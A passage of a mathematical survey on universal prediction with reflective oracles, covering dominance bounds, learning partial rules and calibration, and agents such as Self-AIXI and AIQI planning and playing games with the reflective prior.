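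A direct argument almost gives the result. For every nonempty string of bits p, let G_p be a machine that runs p as a self-delimiting program and, if p prints a number i, samples from the completion of machine i. If p never prints a number, G_p hangs and the oracle completes it like any other machine. We give half the total weight to an ordinary list of all machines, with machine i weighted in proportion to 1/(i(i+1)), and the other half to the machines G_p.

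The weight of G_p should be close to 2^(−length of p). We can't use exactly these weights, because their sum over all strings is infinite, and their sum over the self-delimiting programs that halt is Ω, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. Instead, we put a self-delimiting code for the length of p in front of p and base the weight on the combined length. The Elias gamma code, which writes 20 as 000010100, adds 19 bits when p is 1,000 bits long. With this code, the weights of all the machines G_p sum to exactly 1 before we halve them.

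If the shortest program for i has 1,000 bits, the corresponding machine G_p has weight 2^(−1020), where one of the 20 extra bits comes from the halving. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of π_i by at most K(i) + 20 bits. The extra term grows with the logarithm of K(i), so this bound is slightly worse than the one from complexity weights.

We can replace the growing term with a constant by using the fact that Q is also on the ordinary list. Let Q use complexity weights, and let v be the weight of Q in the estimable mixture ξ. Then

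ξ(x) ≥ v Q̄(x) ≥ v 2^(−K(i)) π_i(x).

The loss of ξ exceeds that of π_i by at most K(i) + log(1/v) bits, where log(1/v) is the same for every hypothesis and sequence. The ordinary universal prior has the same property, because its class also contains its mixtures.

The constant may be large. If v is 2^(−2000), the bound for a hypothesis with K(i) = 1,000 is 3,000 bits, compared with 1,020 bits from the direct argument. The bound with the constant is smaller than the direct one only if K(i) is at least 2^1000. It matters for the theorem, but no one could write down a hypothesis that complex.

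The argument through Q works for any estimable mixture that gives every machine a positive weight and whose weights have an estimable sum. The prior of Fallenstein and colleagues, with weights proportional to 2^(−program length), meets these conditions for a suitable choice of programming language. Rejection sampling was therefore enough in 2015 to get a bound of K(i) plus a constant, although this proof of the bound uses the later machine Q. Neither dominance nor this form of the bound requires complexity weights. Q is still more general, since it gives each hypothesis exactly the constant w_i for any lower semicomputable weights, and the same method applies to M.

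### A prior that encodes its whole class

Dominant members of the class can differ in what one can compute from their predictions. Kusum proves that for any measure ρ that gives every string a positive probability, there is another measure that is always between half of ρ and twice ρ, but that no program can compute from the predictions of ρ. The second measure encodes an infinite sequence of bits that is not computable from ρ. After the nth of the histories 0, 10, 110 and so on, it doubles ρ's odds of a 1 if the nth bit is 1, and halves them if the bit is 0. Comparing the two measures' predictions would reveal the bits, so the second measure is not computable from ρ either. No sequence can begin with more than one of these histories, so the change affects at most one prediction along any sequence.

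Kusum uses the same histories to build a dominant member from which a program can compute every measure in the reflective class. Starting from Q̄ with complexity weights, the construction numbers all pairs consisting of a machine and a history. Suppose the completion of the machine in pair number n gives 1 the probability p after the history in that pair. The new prior then predicts a 1 after the nth special history with probability

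1/3 + p/3.

For example, the new prior stores p = 0.6 as a prediction of about 0.533. A program recovers p by multiplying this prediction by 3 and subtracting 1. Everywhere else, the new prior makes the same predictions as Q̄.

The stored predictions are always between 1/3 and 2/3, so even at a special history the new prior gives each bit at least a third of the probability that Q̄ gives it. At most one factor changes along any sequence, the one for the bit immediately after the first 0. The new prior therefore gives every string at least 1/3 of its probability under Q̄, and the additional loss is at most log 3, or about 1.6 bits. A machine with the oracle can estimate all of the new predictions, so the new prior belongs to the reflective class, and it and Q̄ dominate each other.

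A program with access only to the new prior's predictions can compute any member of the class by looking up the predictions for the right histories, most of which never occur in the data. The shortest such program for a measure is as long as the measure's shortest ordinary description, up to a constant. It is an open question whether Q̄ has this property without the modification, and whether any dominant member of the class lacks it.

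## What the reflective prior can learn

Dominance compares a predictor with complete hypotheses, which assign a probability to every symbol of a sequence. But many regularities are partial. A rule may determine every second bit and leave the others free, or only set limits on the probabilities. The ordinary universal prior M can fail to become certain of the bits that such a rule determines. The universal prior for the reflective class learns every computable rule of this kind, because the class contains corrected copies of the prior itself.

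### Every second bit repeats the one before

Suppose the odd bits of a sequence are arbitrary and each even bit repeats the bit before it, as in 0011110011. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter observed that any child would soon predict the even bits, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's method would. The usual convergence theorem doesn't apply if no computable source generates the odd bits. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) relates the problem to classifying images. If a sequence alternates between images and their labels, a simple rule may determine the labels even if no computable process generates the images.

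M can fail on such a sequence, as it did in joint AIXI's copying environment, while the normalised prior M_norm always learns the rule. To defeat M, Lattimore and colleagues first construct a finite string z for which M assigns very little probability to either one-bit extension. They choose a number n and start with z empty. They then compute increasing approximations to M(z0) and M(z1) until one of them exceeds 2^(−n), add the other bit to z, and repeat. Each rejected string has probability above 2^(−n), and no two of them can begin the same sequence. There are therefore fewer than 2^n rejected strings, so z eventually stops growing. At that point, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^(−n).

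M(z) itself is much larger, because a program can carry out this search and print z as it grows. The program needs only n and a fixed set of instructions. For n = 100, the Elias gamma code takes 13 bits. If the instructions take 50 bits, M(z) is at least 2^(−63), while M(z0) and M(z1) together are at most 2^(−99). After z, M therefore gives the two possible next bits a total probability of at most 2^(−36). Nearly all the probability is missing, much of it because the search program prints z and then runs forever without printing anything else.

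Joining such strings together, with n growing fast enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier text, gives an infinite sequence on which this happens infinitely often. Lattimore and colleagues then write every bit twice. Any program that prints part of the original sequence and then stops printing can be turned into a program, longer by a fixed number of bits, that prints the doubled sequence and stops halfway through a pair. M therefore loses at least a fixed fraction of its probability at infinitely many even positions, so its probability for the correct bit doesn't converge to 1.

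This failure is mild. M's probability for the correct even bit stays above some positive constant, and its probability for the wrong bit goes to zero. Someone who always guessed the bit with the higher probability under M would make only finitely many mistakes on the even positions.

### Why normalisation helps

The proof for M_norm starts with the programs that print the history followed by the wrong bit. Since the rule is computable, we can find the first mistake in a program's output and cut the output off there. Each program then outputs a single finite string, as if it were self-delimiting. By the coding theorem, M therefore gives the history with the wrong bit at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of that finite string. Changing the last bit changes K by at most a constant, so the value of 2^(−K) for the history with the correct bit is the same to within a constant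 factor.

M gives the correct continuation much more weight than this, because the programs that produce it do not need to specify where the string ends. Lattimore and colleagues cite a theorem by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, unpublished at the time, that the ratio of 2^(−K(x)) to M(x) goes to zero along every infinite sequence, so the wrong bit's share of the normalised prediction also goes to zero. The proof gives no rate of convergence.

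Removing the missing probability in some other way may not work. Suppose we give all of M's missing probability at each even position to the bit that would break the rule. The result is a proper measure that still dominates every computable measure. But it gives the correct even bits the same conditional probabilities as M, so it fails on the same sequence. A reflective oracle can also assign missing probability to the wrong bits, so we need a different argument for the reflective prior.

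### Hypotheses that refer to the predictor

Kusum makes this argument in a preprint from a project for the PIBBSS research fellowship. The preprint lists no journal or conference, so referees have probably not checked it. However, the main proofs are short and use standard inequalities and established properties of the reflective class.

Let Q̄ be the universal prior for the reflective class with complexity weights. Suppose a program can compute the predictions of another measure ν if it receives the forecasts of Q̄ to whatever precision it requests. A machine with the oracle can provide these forecasts by binary search, so it can estimate the predictions of ν and sample from them. So ν belongs to the reflective class, and Q̄ dominates it. The total loss of Q̄ therefore exceeds that of ν by at most the length of the program plus a constant. Kusum's results all come from choosing a suitable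 ν.

For example, let ν swap the two forecasts of Q̄, giving a 1 the probability that Q̄ gives a 0. Suppose an opponent always chooses the bit to which Q̄ gives the lower probability, a strategy that defeats every estimable predictor. Then ν gains on Q̄ whenever the two forecasts are unequal, and by more than 0.58 bits whenever Q̄ gives the chosen bit a probability below 0.4. If ν can gain at most 100 bits in total, Q̄ can give the chosen bit a probability below 0.4 at most 170 times. The forecasts of Q̄ must therefore approach 1/2, which is the best any predictor could do against this opponent.

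The same reasoning does not work for M. A copy that corrects M's predictions depends on ratios that no program can approximate from below, so the copy is not guaranteed to belong to M's class. Class membership therefore matters for prediction as well as for agents, even though the basic loss bound does not require it.

The program only ever receives approximate forecasts, so the predictions of ν can't jump at a threshold such as 1/2.

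Every measure that a program can compute from the forecasts of Q̄ therefore belongs to the class. Conversely, if the prior is modified to store the predictions of every member of the class, a program can compute each member from the modified prior's forecasts. Kusum also shows that if two dominant priors both encode exactly the whole class, the shortest programs that compute a given member from their forecasts differ in length by at most a constant, however each prior stores the class.

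### Learning limits on the next bit

Kusum's main theorem concerns rules that give a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the probability of a 1 after each history x. The rule about repeated bits sets both bounds equal to the previous bit at even positions, and uses 0 and 1 at odd positions, which excludes nothing. A noisy sensor might have bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 everywhere. Each pair of bounds allows a set of probability measures, which Kosoy (2017) calls an incomplete model in *Forecasting using incomplete models*. The bounds must be computable, but the theorem applies whichever measure in the set is the true source, even an uncomputable one.

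The proof compares Q̄ with a copy that moves each forecast to the nearest value allowed by the bounds l and u. A program can compute this copy from the bounds and the forecasts of Q̄, so the copy belongs to the reflective class. On every sequence, the total loss of Q̄ exceeds that of the copy by at most K(l,u) + C bits, where K(l,u) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for the bounds and C is the same for all bounds and sources.

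At a given history, let p be the probability Q̄ gives a 1, q the corrected probability, and r the true one. The expected gain of the copy at this step, in bits, is

r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If p lies within the bounds, then q = p and the gain is zero. If p is below l, then q = l and r is at least l. The copy assigns more probability to a 1 than Q̄ does, so its expected gain rises with r and is smallest when r = q. The case where p is above u is symmetric. When r = q, the formula is the relative entropy between the two forecasts, which is at least 2(q − p)²/ln 2 bits by Pinsker's inequality.

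For example, let p = 0.3 and l = 0.5, so that q = 0.5. If the true probability is 0.7, the copy gains 0.37 bits on average. If it is 0.5, the lowest value the rule allows, the copy gains 0.126 bits on average. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a gain of at least 0.115 bits.

Let d be the distance from the forecast of Q̄ to the allowed interval, which equals |q − p|. Adding up the expected gains over all steps gives

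2·E[Σ d²] ≤ (K(l,u) + C)·ln 2,

where E is the expected value under the true source. The sum on the left covers an infinite sequence, so d converges to zero with probability 1.

If K(l,u) + C is 100 bits, the expected sum of the d² is at most 34.66. Each violation larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such violations is at most about 3,466. For violations larger than 0.2, the expected number is at most about 866. These figures are only an illustration, because C depends on the choice of Q̄ and nobody has calculated it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Q̄ learns where the true probability lies within the bounds.

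Kusum extends the result to events that involve the next m bits, such as "at least one of the next three bits is a 1". Since these groups of bits overlap, the proof uses m copies of Q̄. Each copy starts at a different position and corrects one group of m bits after another. The bound on the expected sum is then m times as large, with up to ⌈log m⌉ additional bits to specify the starting position.

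### Rules for selected bits

When a deterministic rule predicts only some of the bits, both bounds equal the predicted bit wherever the rule applies and allow any probability elsewhere. The theorem applies to any sequence that obeys the rule, even an uncomputable one, because we can take the source to be the measure that gives that sequence probability 1. The probability that Q̄ assigns to the predicted bits therefore converges to 1.

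The comparison with the corrected copy also limits the errors of Q̄ in this case. The copy gives every selected bit probability 1 and agrees with Q̄ on all the others, so the total loss of Q̄ on the selected bits is at most K(l,u) + C. If this bound is 100 bits, Q̄ gives the correct selected bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, and a probability below 0.9 at most 657 times. These limits hold on every sequence that obeys the rule, not only on average.

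Rules can also be stochastic. Suppose that each even bit repeats the one before it with probability 0.9, while the odd bits come from an uncomputable source. Kusum proves that Q̄'s forecasts for the even bits converge to the rule's probabilities, with probability 1 under the true source. The rule must be computable, and a program must be able to tell at which histories it applies.

Lattimore and colleagues had left three questions open about M_norm in 2011:

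- Does M_norm also learn stochastic rules?
- How fast does it converge? They suggested that the sum of its errors on the selected bits might be at most a constant times the complexity of the rule.
- Does it learn a rule whose program may run forever instead of declining to predict?

An example of the last kind is a sequence in which bit n is 1 if program n halts and 0 otherwise. A rule can run program n and predict a 1 once the program halts. Those predictions are always correct, but when the bit is 0 the rule never finishes. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such rules.

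Kusum answers the question about stochastic rules only for the reflective prior and says it remains unresolved for the ordinary prior. The bound on total loss also gives a rate for Q̄ but not for M_norm. Neither result covers rules that may run forever. Research on selected bits has continued, for example in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026), so the 2011 list may be out of date.

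### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of about 70% happen about 70% of the time. The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian predictor is calibrated with probability 1 according to its own prior. This does not guarantee calibration when the prior is wrong, as with the predictor that considers only two biased coins when the real coin is fair. Kusum proves a form of calibration for Q̄ that holds on every sequence.

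The proof again uses altered copies. Let p be the forecast probability of a 1, and let w be a weight between 0 and 1 computable from p. For a small number y, the copy multiplies the probability of a 1 by 1 + yw(1 − p) and that of a 0 by 1 − ywp. With y = 0.1, w = 1 and p = 0.7, the probability of a 1 rises to 0.721 and that of a 0 falls to 0.279. If 1s kept occurring more often than Q̄ forecasts, the probability this copy assigns to the observed sequence would grow without limit relative to Q̄'s, which dominance rules out. A copy with a negative y shows that 1s can't keep occurring less often than Q̄ forecasts.

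Let W be the total weight so far and A the most the copy can gain, measured in natural logarithms. The weighted average of the outcomes exceeds that of the forecasts by at most A/(yW) + y. If y = 0.01, the maximum gain is 100 bits and W is one million, the excess is at most about 0.017. As W grows, we can use smaller and smaller values of y, so the average error goes to zero.

To check the forecasts between 0.69 and 0.71, we choose weights that are zero outside this range and rise gradually to 1 inside it. They have to rise gradually because, like the predictions of ν, they can't jump at a threshold. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted share of 1s gets arbitrarily close to the range from 0.69 to 0.71. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. Q̄ is calibrated against the opponent who always picks the less likely bit because its forecasts approach 1/2.

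### Forecasting with a market

Kosoy had already shown in 2017 that a forecaster can learn incomplete models even when the true source is not among its hypotheses. An incomplete model here is any convex set of probability measures on infinite sequences, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. Under mild conditions, any countable family of such models has a forecaster that converges with probability 1 to every model in the family that the source satisfies.

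Kosoy's forecasts work like prices in a betting market. Each model has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the source satisfies the model but the prices do not. The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit, which limits how much each can win. The prices must therefore converge to every model that the source satisfies. A relative of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, as it does for reflective oracles.

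Computable bounds on the next bit form a countable family, so Kosoy's theorem already implies that some forecaster learns them all. Kusum adds an explicit limit on the errors and shows that the universal prior for the reflective class learns these bounds without a specially designed forecaster. Kosoy's result is more general in that the observations need not be bits and the forecasts concern the whole future. In the example with repeated bits, Kosoy's forecaster becomes certain that any given later pair will match too, while Kusum's theorem covers only a fixed number of upcoming bits.

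Kosoy notes that predicting single bits is related to "sleeping experts" in online learning. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) describes these as experts who may abstain at some steps. Kusum's corrected copy treats a rule for selected bits similarly. Where the rule makes no prediction, the copy repeats the forecast of Q̄, so those steps do not affect the comparison. With a finite list of experts, a program can average the predictions of those that don't abstain. The reflective prior learns all the computable rules that always either predict or abstain, even though no program can list exactly those rules.

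## Agents that plan and play games with the reflective prior

An agent that predicts with the reflective prior also has to act on its predictions. If its best policy lies outside the reflective class, other agents that use the same class can't learn to predict it. A machine with the oracle can estimate each action's expected reward, but it cannot determine whether two actions are exactly tied. One more query to the oracle solves this problem, so the best policy stays in the class.

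### Choosing between actions

Suppose an agent knows its environment, and a machine with the oracle can estimate the probabilities of the percepts. The value V(a) of an action a is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes a now and acts optimally afterwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The machine can calculate this value for a limited number of steps, and later rewards add at most the total weight of the remaining steps. If each step counts half as much as the one before, ten steps determine the value to within 1/1024. Values are therefore oracle-estimable, provided that the total weight of the remaining steps is estimable too.

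If actions α and β are worth 0.6 and 0.5, estimates accurate to within 0.04 are enough to show that α is better. If both are worth 0.6, an agent that keeps refining its estimates until they show that one action is better will never act.

Leike and colleagues therefore construct a machine that prints α with probability

½(V(α) − V(β) + 1)

and otherwise prints β. The machine can sample from this probability because it can estimate both values. The agent queries the oracle about whether the machine prints α with probability above 1/2, then takes α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent takes α. With the values reversed it is 0.45, and the agent takes β. In an exact tie the probability is 1/2, so the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. The machine halts with probability 1,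 so there is no missing probability that could distort the comparison. With more than two actions, the agent compares each one with the best so far.

The resulting policy is in the reflective class because a machine with the oracle carries out every step. Leike and colleagues note that Fallenstein and colleagues stated this result in 2015 without proof. A deterministic optimal policy also exists, but it is typically outside the class. The agent can follow the oracle's answer without knowing whether there was a tie. If the oracle is limit computable, so are the agent's action probabilities, without the small loss that made AIXI limit computable.

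### Why percepts need their own symbols

An agent that doesn't know its environment needs a prior over environments, and to build a dominant mixture we need a list of them. A machine that represents an environment reads the history and the latest action and should then print a percept, but it may run forever without printing one. An oracle that can complete only action probabilities can't supply the missing percept. We also can't admit only environments that need no completion, because we would have no way to list them.

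Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle that distinguishes types of symbols. Separate oracles for actions and percepts would work only if we constructed them together. An environment can contain other players, and players query an oracle about their environment, so each oracle would have to answer queries about machines that call the other.

Suppose a machine prints the action "heads" with probability 0.2, prints the percept "win" with probability 0.5, and otherwise hangs. The only other action is "tails", and the only other percept is "lose". As a player's strategy, the machine has a completion that gives "heads" a probability between 0.2 and 1 and "tails" the rest. As an environment, it has a completion that gives "win" a probability between 0.5 and 1 and "lose" the rest. The same method works when players have different sets of actions. The bit encoding that Leike and colleagues used also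 works, but their algorithms then have to handle individual bits.

### Players who know each other's strategies

In the games that Wyeth and colleagues study, all players act simultaneously, and each then receives its own percept. Each player's environment consists of the game and the other players. If the game is computable and the other players' strategies are in the reflective class, this environment is oracle-estimable, so the player has a best response in the class. The three main results of Wyeth and colleagues differ in what the players know.

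| Players | What they know | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses to the actual strategies | The game and each other's strategies | Any computable game | A Nash equilibrium from the start |
| Bayesian players | Their own payoffs and everyone's past actions | Computable repeated games | Play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, with probability 1 |
| Thompson-sampling players | Only their own actions and percepts | Any computable game | The probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1 |

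If every player's machine computes a best response to the other machines, the definitions are circular. Like the machine Q, each machine can still obtain the descriptions it needs and pass them to the oracle instead of simulating the other players. The resulting strategies are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the two coins match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. Let a and b be the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 show heads. For player 1, heads is worth b and tails is worth 1 − b. The machine that compares them prints heads with probability

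½(b − (1 − b) + 1) = b,

so player 1 shows heads if the oracle answers that b is above 1/2. For player 2, heads is worth 1 − a and tails is worth a, so player 2 shows heads if the oracle answers that 1 − a is above 1/2.

If b, the probability that player 2 shows heads, were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads. Player 2 would then always show tails, so b would be 0. If b were below 1/2, player 1 would always show tails, player 2 would always show heads, and b would be 1. So b must be 1/2, and by the same reasoning so must a, the probability that player 1 shows heads. Both players therefore flip fair coins under every reflective oracle, although neither machine is programmed to do so. In the repeated game, what happens in one round doesn't change the value of later rounds to either player, so the same calculation applies to every round.

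The strategies are optimal even after histories that the players would never produce, a property called subgame perfection. With a limit-computable oracle, the strategies are also limit computable. But the theorem doesn't show how players could learn each other's strategies.

### Learning an opponent's strategy

For players who have to learn, Wyeth and colleagues use Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem and adopt its assumptions. The players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's actions after each round, but doesn't need to know the others' payoffs. It treats the others' strategies as independent, predicts each one with the dominant mixture of strategies, and plays a best response to these predictions.

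Since the mixture is in the reflective class, this best response can be too. The mixture therefore gives positive weight to the strategies that the opponents use, which is the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer require. Their theorem implies that for every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Here "close" means that, with high probability, the probabilities of future play are nearly the same as in the equilibrium. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

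In matching pennies, suppose player 1 expects player 2 to show heads with probability 70%. Player 1 then shows heads every time. If player 2 learns to predict this, player 2 will switch to tails, and player 1's expectation will be wrong. This can't last, because both players learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that players who care almost only about the current round eventually choose heads and tails with about equal probability. For more patient players, ε must be smaller to restrict their choices in a single round. If each round counts 99% as much as the one before, the current round carries only 1% of the total weight, so an equilibrium with ε = 0.01 allows any choice in that round.

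The players in the theorem randomise even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. Such a response may be outside the reflective class, and the oracle can produce the exact ties at which these players randomise.

Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that this convergence follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. However, they constructed a class of environments, while the theorem needs a class of strategies, and they did not prove that the theorem's conditions hold. They also thought the players must know that everyone else is Bayesian. The later paper, which shares two authors with theirs, constructs the class of strategies and proves that the conditions hold. It also shows that players don't need this knowledge, because each player's prior covers every strategy in the class, including those that are not a best response to anything.

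### Learning the game as well

When the game is also unknown, Bayesian players can fail to approach an equilibrium even if their priors contain a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins the rest. Against the other's current strategy, player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

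Neither player deviates, because each has a dogmatic prior under which any deviation will probably be followed by zero reward forever. This could not happen if the players knew the repeated game, because they would know that no such punishment exists.

Thompson sampling makes the players explore. A Thompson-sampling player draws one environment at random according to its posterior weights and follows an optimal policy for that environment. It draws again once the total discount weight of the remaining steps has fallen to a small fraction of what it was at the last draw. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before and the fraction is 1%, the player draws again after 44 steps. The fraction shrinks over time, so the player follows later policies for longer.

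A player that gives environments without the punishment a total weight of 1% draws one of them about once in 100 draws. If the optimal policy for the drawn environment deviates from the player's usual pattern, the player deviates too, and the first reward it receives afterwards rules out the punishment.

Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected difference between its value and the best possible value converges to zero in every environment of the class. The theorem is about a single agent, but Wyeth and colleagues can apply it to each player separately because the Thompson-sampling strategies are in the reflective class, so each player's environment, including its opponents, is in the class of environments. The probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response therefore converges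 to 1.

This covers all computable games, including those that never repeat a round, and the players don't need to know at first that they have opponents. In matching pennies, they can't stay in the pattern where one player wins two thirds of the rounds. But they learn only about situations they encounter, so unlike players who know each other's strategies, they may have strategies that are bad after histories that never occur.

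Thompson sampling also places stricter requirements on the prior's weights than prediction does. With complexity weights, which sum to less than 1, the player sometimes fails to draw any environment. For prediction, the machine Q made up for the missing weight by completing the mixture, but a completed mixture doesn't provide the individual weights that Thompson sampling needs. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but Wyeth and colleagues do not know whether the results would sum to 1. Their proof therefore assumes estimable weights that sum to 1.

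These weights also make up for the machine's lack of memory. A machine that prints one action at a time cannot remember which environment it drew earlier. Instead, it calculates how likely each environment is to have been drawn, given the actions taken since then, and averages the corresponding optimal policies with these probabilities as weights. The resulting policy gives each action the same probability as a player who remembers the draw would.

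### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces planning with self-prediction. It has one mixture over environments and another over its own possible policies. For each available action, it calculates the expected reward, assuming it will later act as the second mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Some practical learning systems already train a model on the results of a computationally intensive search so that the model can narrow later searches. Self-AIXI goes further by doing no search.

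Self-AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict itself only if its own policy is in the class of policies it considers. Catt and colleagues assumed this without giving an example of such a class, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that the reflective class is one. With dominant mixtures from the reflective classes of policies and environments, Self-AIXI's action values are oracle-estimable, and the oracle can break ties in the usual way.

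An example in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) shows that accurate self-prediction does not guarantee good actions. An agent on an island can jump into the water, where it can either swim to a better island or let itself drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, swimming across 1, and drowning 0. If the agent expects to swim with probability 40% once it is in the water, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays. It would swim if it jumped, since swimming is better than drowning, but it never jumps and so never finds this out. An agent that planned both steps would jump and swim across.

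Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance, but they exclude such cases by assuming that the agent is "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth objects that this essentially assumes the conclusion. Wyeth and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this assumption by adding random exploration. It proves that Self-AIXI's value is eventually within ε of the best possible value. With two actions and an exploration rate of 10%, the agent takes each action at least 5% of the time. If it repeatedly meets choices like the one on the island, it will sometimes jump and find that it usually swims. Jumping is then worth about 0.95, because the agent still drowns in 5% of cases.

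The guarantee is limited because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current situation. An agent that has drowned while exploring has no better option left, so it counts as optimal from then on. The result for Thompson sampling has the same limitation.

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, an agent that predicts, for each action, its total discounted reward over a fixed number of future steps, rather than modelling its environment. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it explores. These rewards depend on its later actions, so its hypotheses again have to cover its own behaviour. A reflective oracle provides a suitable class of hypotheses, but Kim and Lee stress that this works only if AIQI can break ties at random. They prove the same kind of eventual ε-optimality for AIQI.

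### One prior over actions and percepts

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter had suggested another approach, giving the agent's actions a universal prior as well and conditioning on those actions. Joint AIXI does this with the ordinary prior M, but its own actions fall outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth replaces M with the universal prior for the reflective class, applied to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. His agent takes the action after which it expects the most reward, and it predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. He calls this AEDT w.r.t. rOSI, short for action evidential decision theory with respect to reflective oracle Solomonoff induction.

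With the oracle, the agent's hypothesis class contains the policy that produces its actions. If the class also contains the environment, the agent's predictions of actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities along the history it experiences, a guarantee that joint AIXI lacks.

Wyeth also shows that the joint prior makes nearly the same predictions as Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures. Multiplying the two mixtures gives a joint measure in the reflective class, so the joint prior dominates it. Conversely, the joint prior's percept predictions define an environment in the class, and its action predictions define a policy in the class. If Self-AIXI gives that environment a weight of 1/1000 and that policy a weight of 1/500, the product of its mixtures is at least 1/500,000 times the joint prior. Self-AIXI's total log-loss then exceeds the joint prior's by at most 19 bits. The two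 agents may still act differently, since a constant factor in the prior can change an agent's behaviour forever, as happens with dogmatic priors.

The advantage of predicting one's own actions is clearest when something interferes with them. Suppose a robot can clean a radioactive room or wait outside. Cleaning is worth 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if radiation disrupts its decisions, which happens 70% of the time. Waiting is worth 0.5. AIXI assumes it will carry out its plan, so it keeps entering the room. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it usually misbehaves there, value cleaning at 0.3, and wait outside. By contrast, AIXI could learn about the faulty robot arm because that fault changed only the effects of its choices.

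Wyeth argues informally that his agent learns to choose nearly optimal actions despite such interference, if the interference is in the reflective class and always leaves every action some fixed chance of occurring. This condition provides exploration, much like the exploration Kim and Lee build in.

The post also claimed to prove a theorem about self-trust, which states that an agent acts almost optimally in a deterministic environment if it is sufficiently confident that it follows its own policy in the true environment. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it does not expect to take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

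The island provides a counterexample. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is in the true environment and will stay where it is, and gives almost all the remaining 1% to the hypothesis that it will jump and drown. To evaluate jumping, it conditions on an action that its main hypothesis rules out, so almost all the weight moves to the drowning hypothesis. Jumping then seems nearly worthless, and the agent stays, as it expected. It gets 0.5 instead of the 1 it could have had, even if its initial confidence is raised to 99.99%.

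### Do the players share an oracle?

All the results about games assume that the players use the same reflective oracle. One can object that sharing an oracle coordinates the players in advance, and that a theory of learning in games should explain this coordination rather than assume it.

This problem does not show up in matching pennies because every reflective oracle gives the informed players the same equilibrium. Suppose instead that two drivers each get a reward of 1 if they choose the same side of the road, and 0 otherwise. Each chooses left if the oracle answers that the other does so with probability above 1/2. There are three consistent solutions: both always choose left, both always choose right, or both choose at random with equal probability. The oracle determines which one occurs. Under some oracles, the drivers coordinate perfectly in the first round, without communication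 or experience. If each driver had a different oracle, one might always choose left and the other right.

Learning may not correct such a mismatch, even in matching pennies. Every strategy belongs to the reflective class of some reflective oracle, but no single oracle's class contains all strategies. An opponent with a different oracle may therefore use a strategy outside the player's class. The player's prior need not dominate that strategy, and the convergence theorems no longer apply.

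A program that searches for a reflective oracle converges to one oracle, so players who use the same program share an oracle in the limit. Their Thompson-sampling strategies are then limit computable, and ordinary programs can approximate them. Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that practical methods could follow. But the oracle may depend on how the program numbers the questions and which candidates it tries first, so players with different programs may end up with different oracles. Even players with the same program may get different answers if they stop it at different stages.

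Wyeth and colleagues consider a shared oracle critical to their results but hard to justify. However, they think the limit computability of some reflective oracles makes it "at least distantly plausible" that people's beliefs and strategies contain a grain of truth. People have roughly similar computing power, and their reasoning about what others think of them has to stop somewhere; a reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. They speculate that a shared oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

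The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that predicts itself, such as Self-AIXI. The agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment, and no other player has to share that oracle. The environment doesn't need to use an oracle, because every estimable environment is in the reflective class whichever oracle the agent uses.

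## Self-prediction without reflective oracles

A reflective oracle answers questions about every machine and assigns all their missing probability to symbols. Other approaches to self-prediction restrict the oracle or do without one. The reflective universal inductor limits its oracle to questions about a single mixture. Logical induction needs no oracle because it uses an ordinary program that improves its beliefs from day to day. Speed priors make predictions computable by giving slow programs less weight, but an agent that runs many programs is slower than any program it considers.

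### An oracle for the predictor's own forecasts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces the reflective universal inductor. It treats the agent and its environment as one machine, which writes all the actions and percepts onto a single tape as bits. Let λ_M(h) be the probability that machine M, running with an oracle, prints a sequence that begins with h. The inductor is the mixture

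ρ(h) = Σ w_M λ_M(h), with the sum running over all permitted machines.

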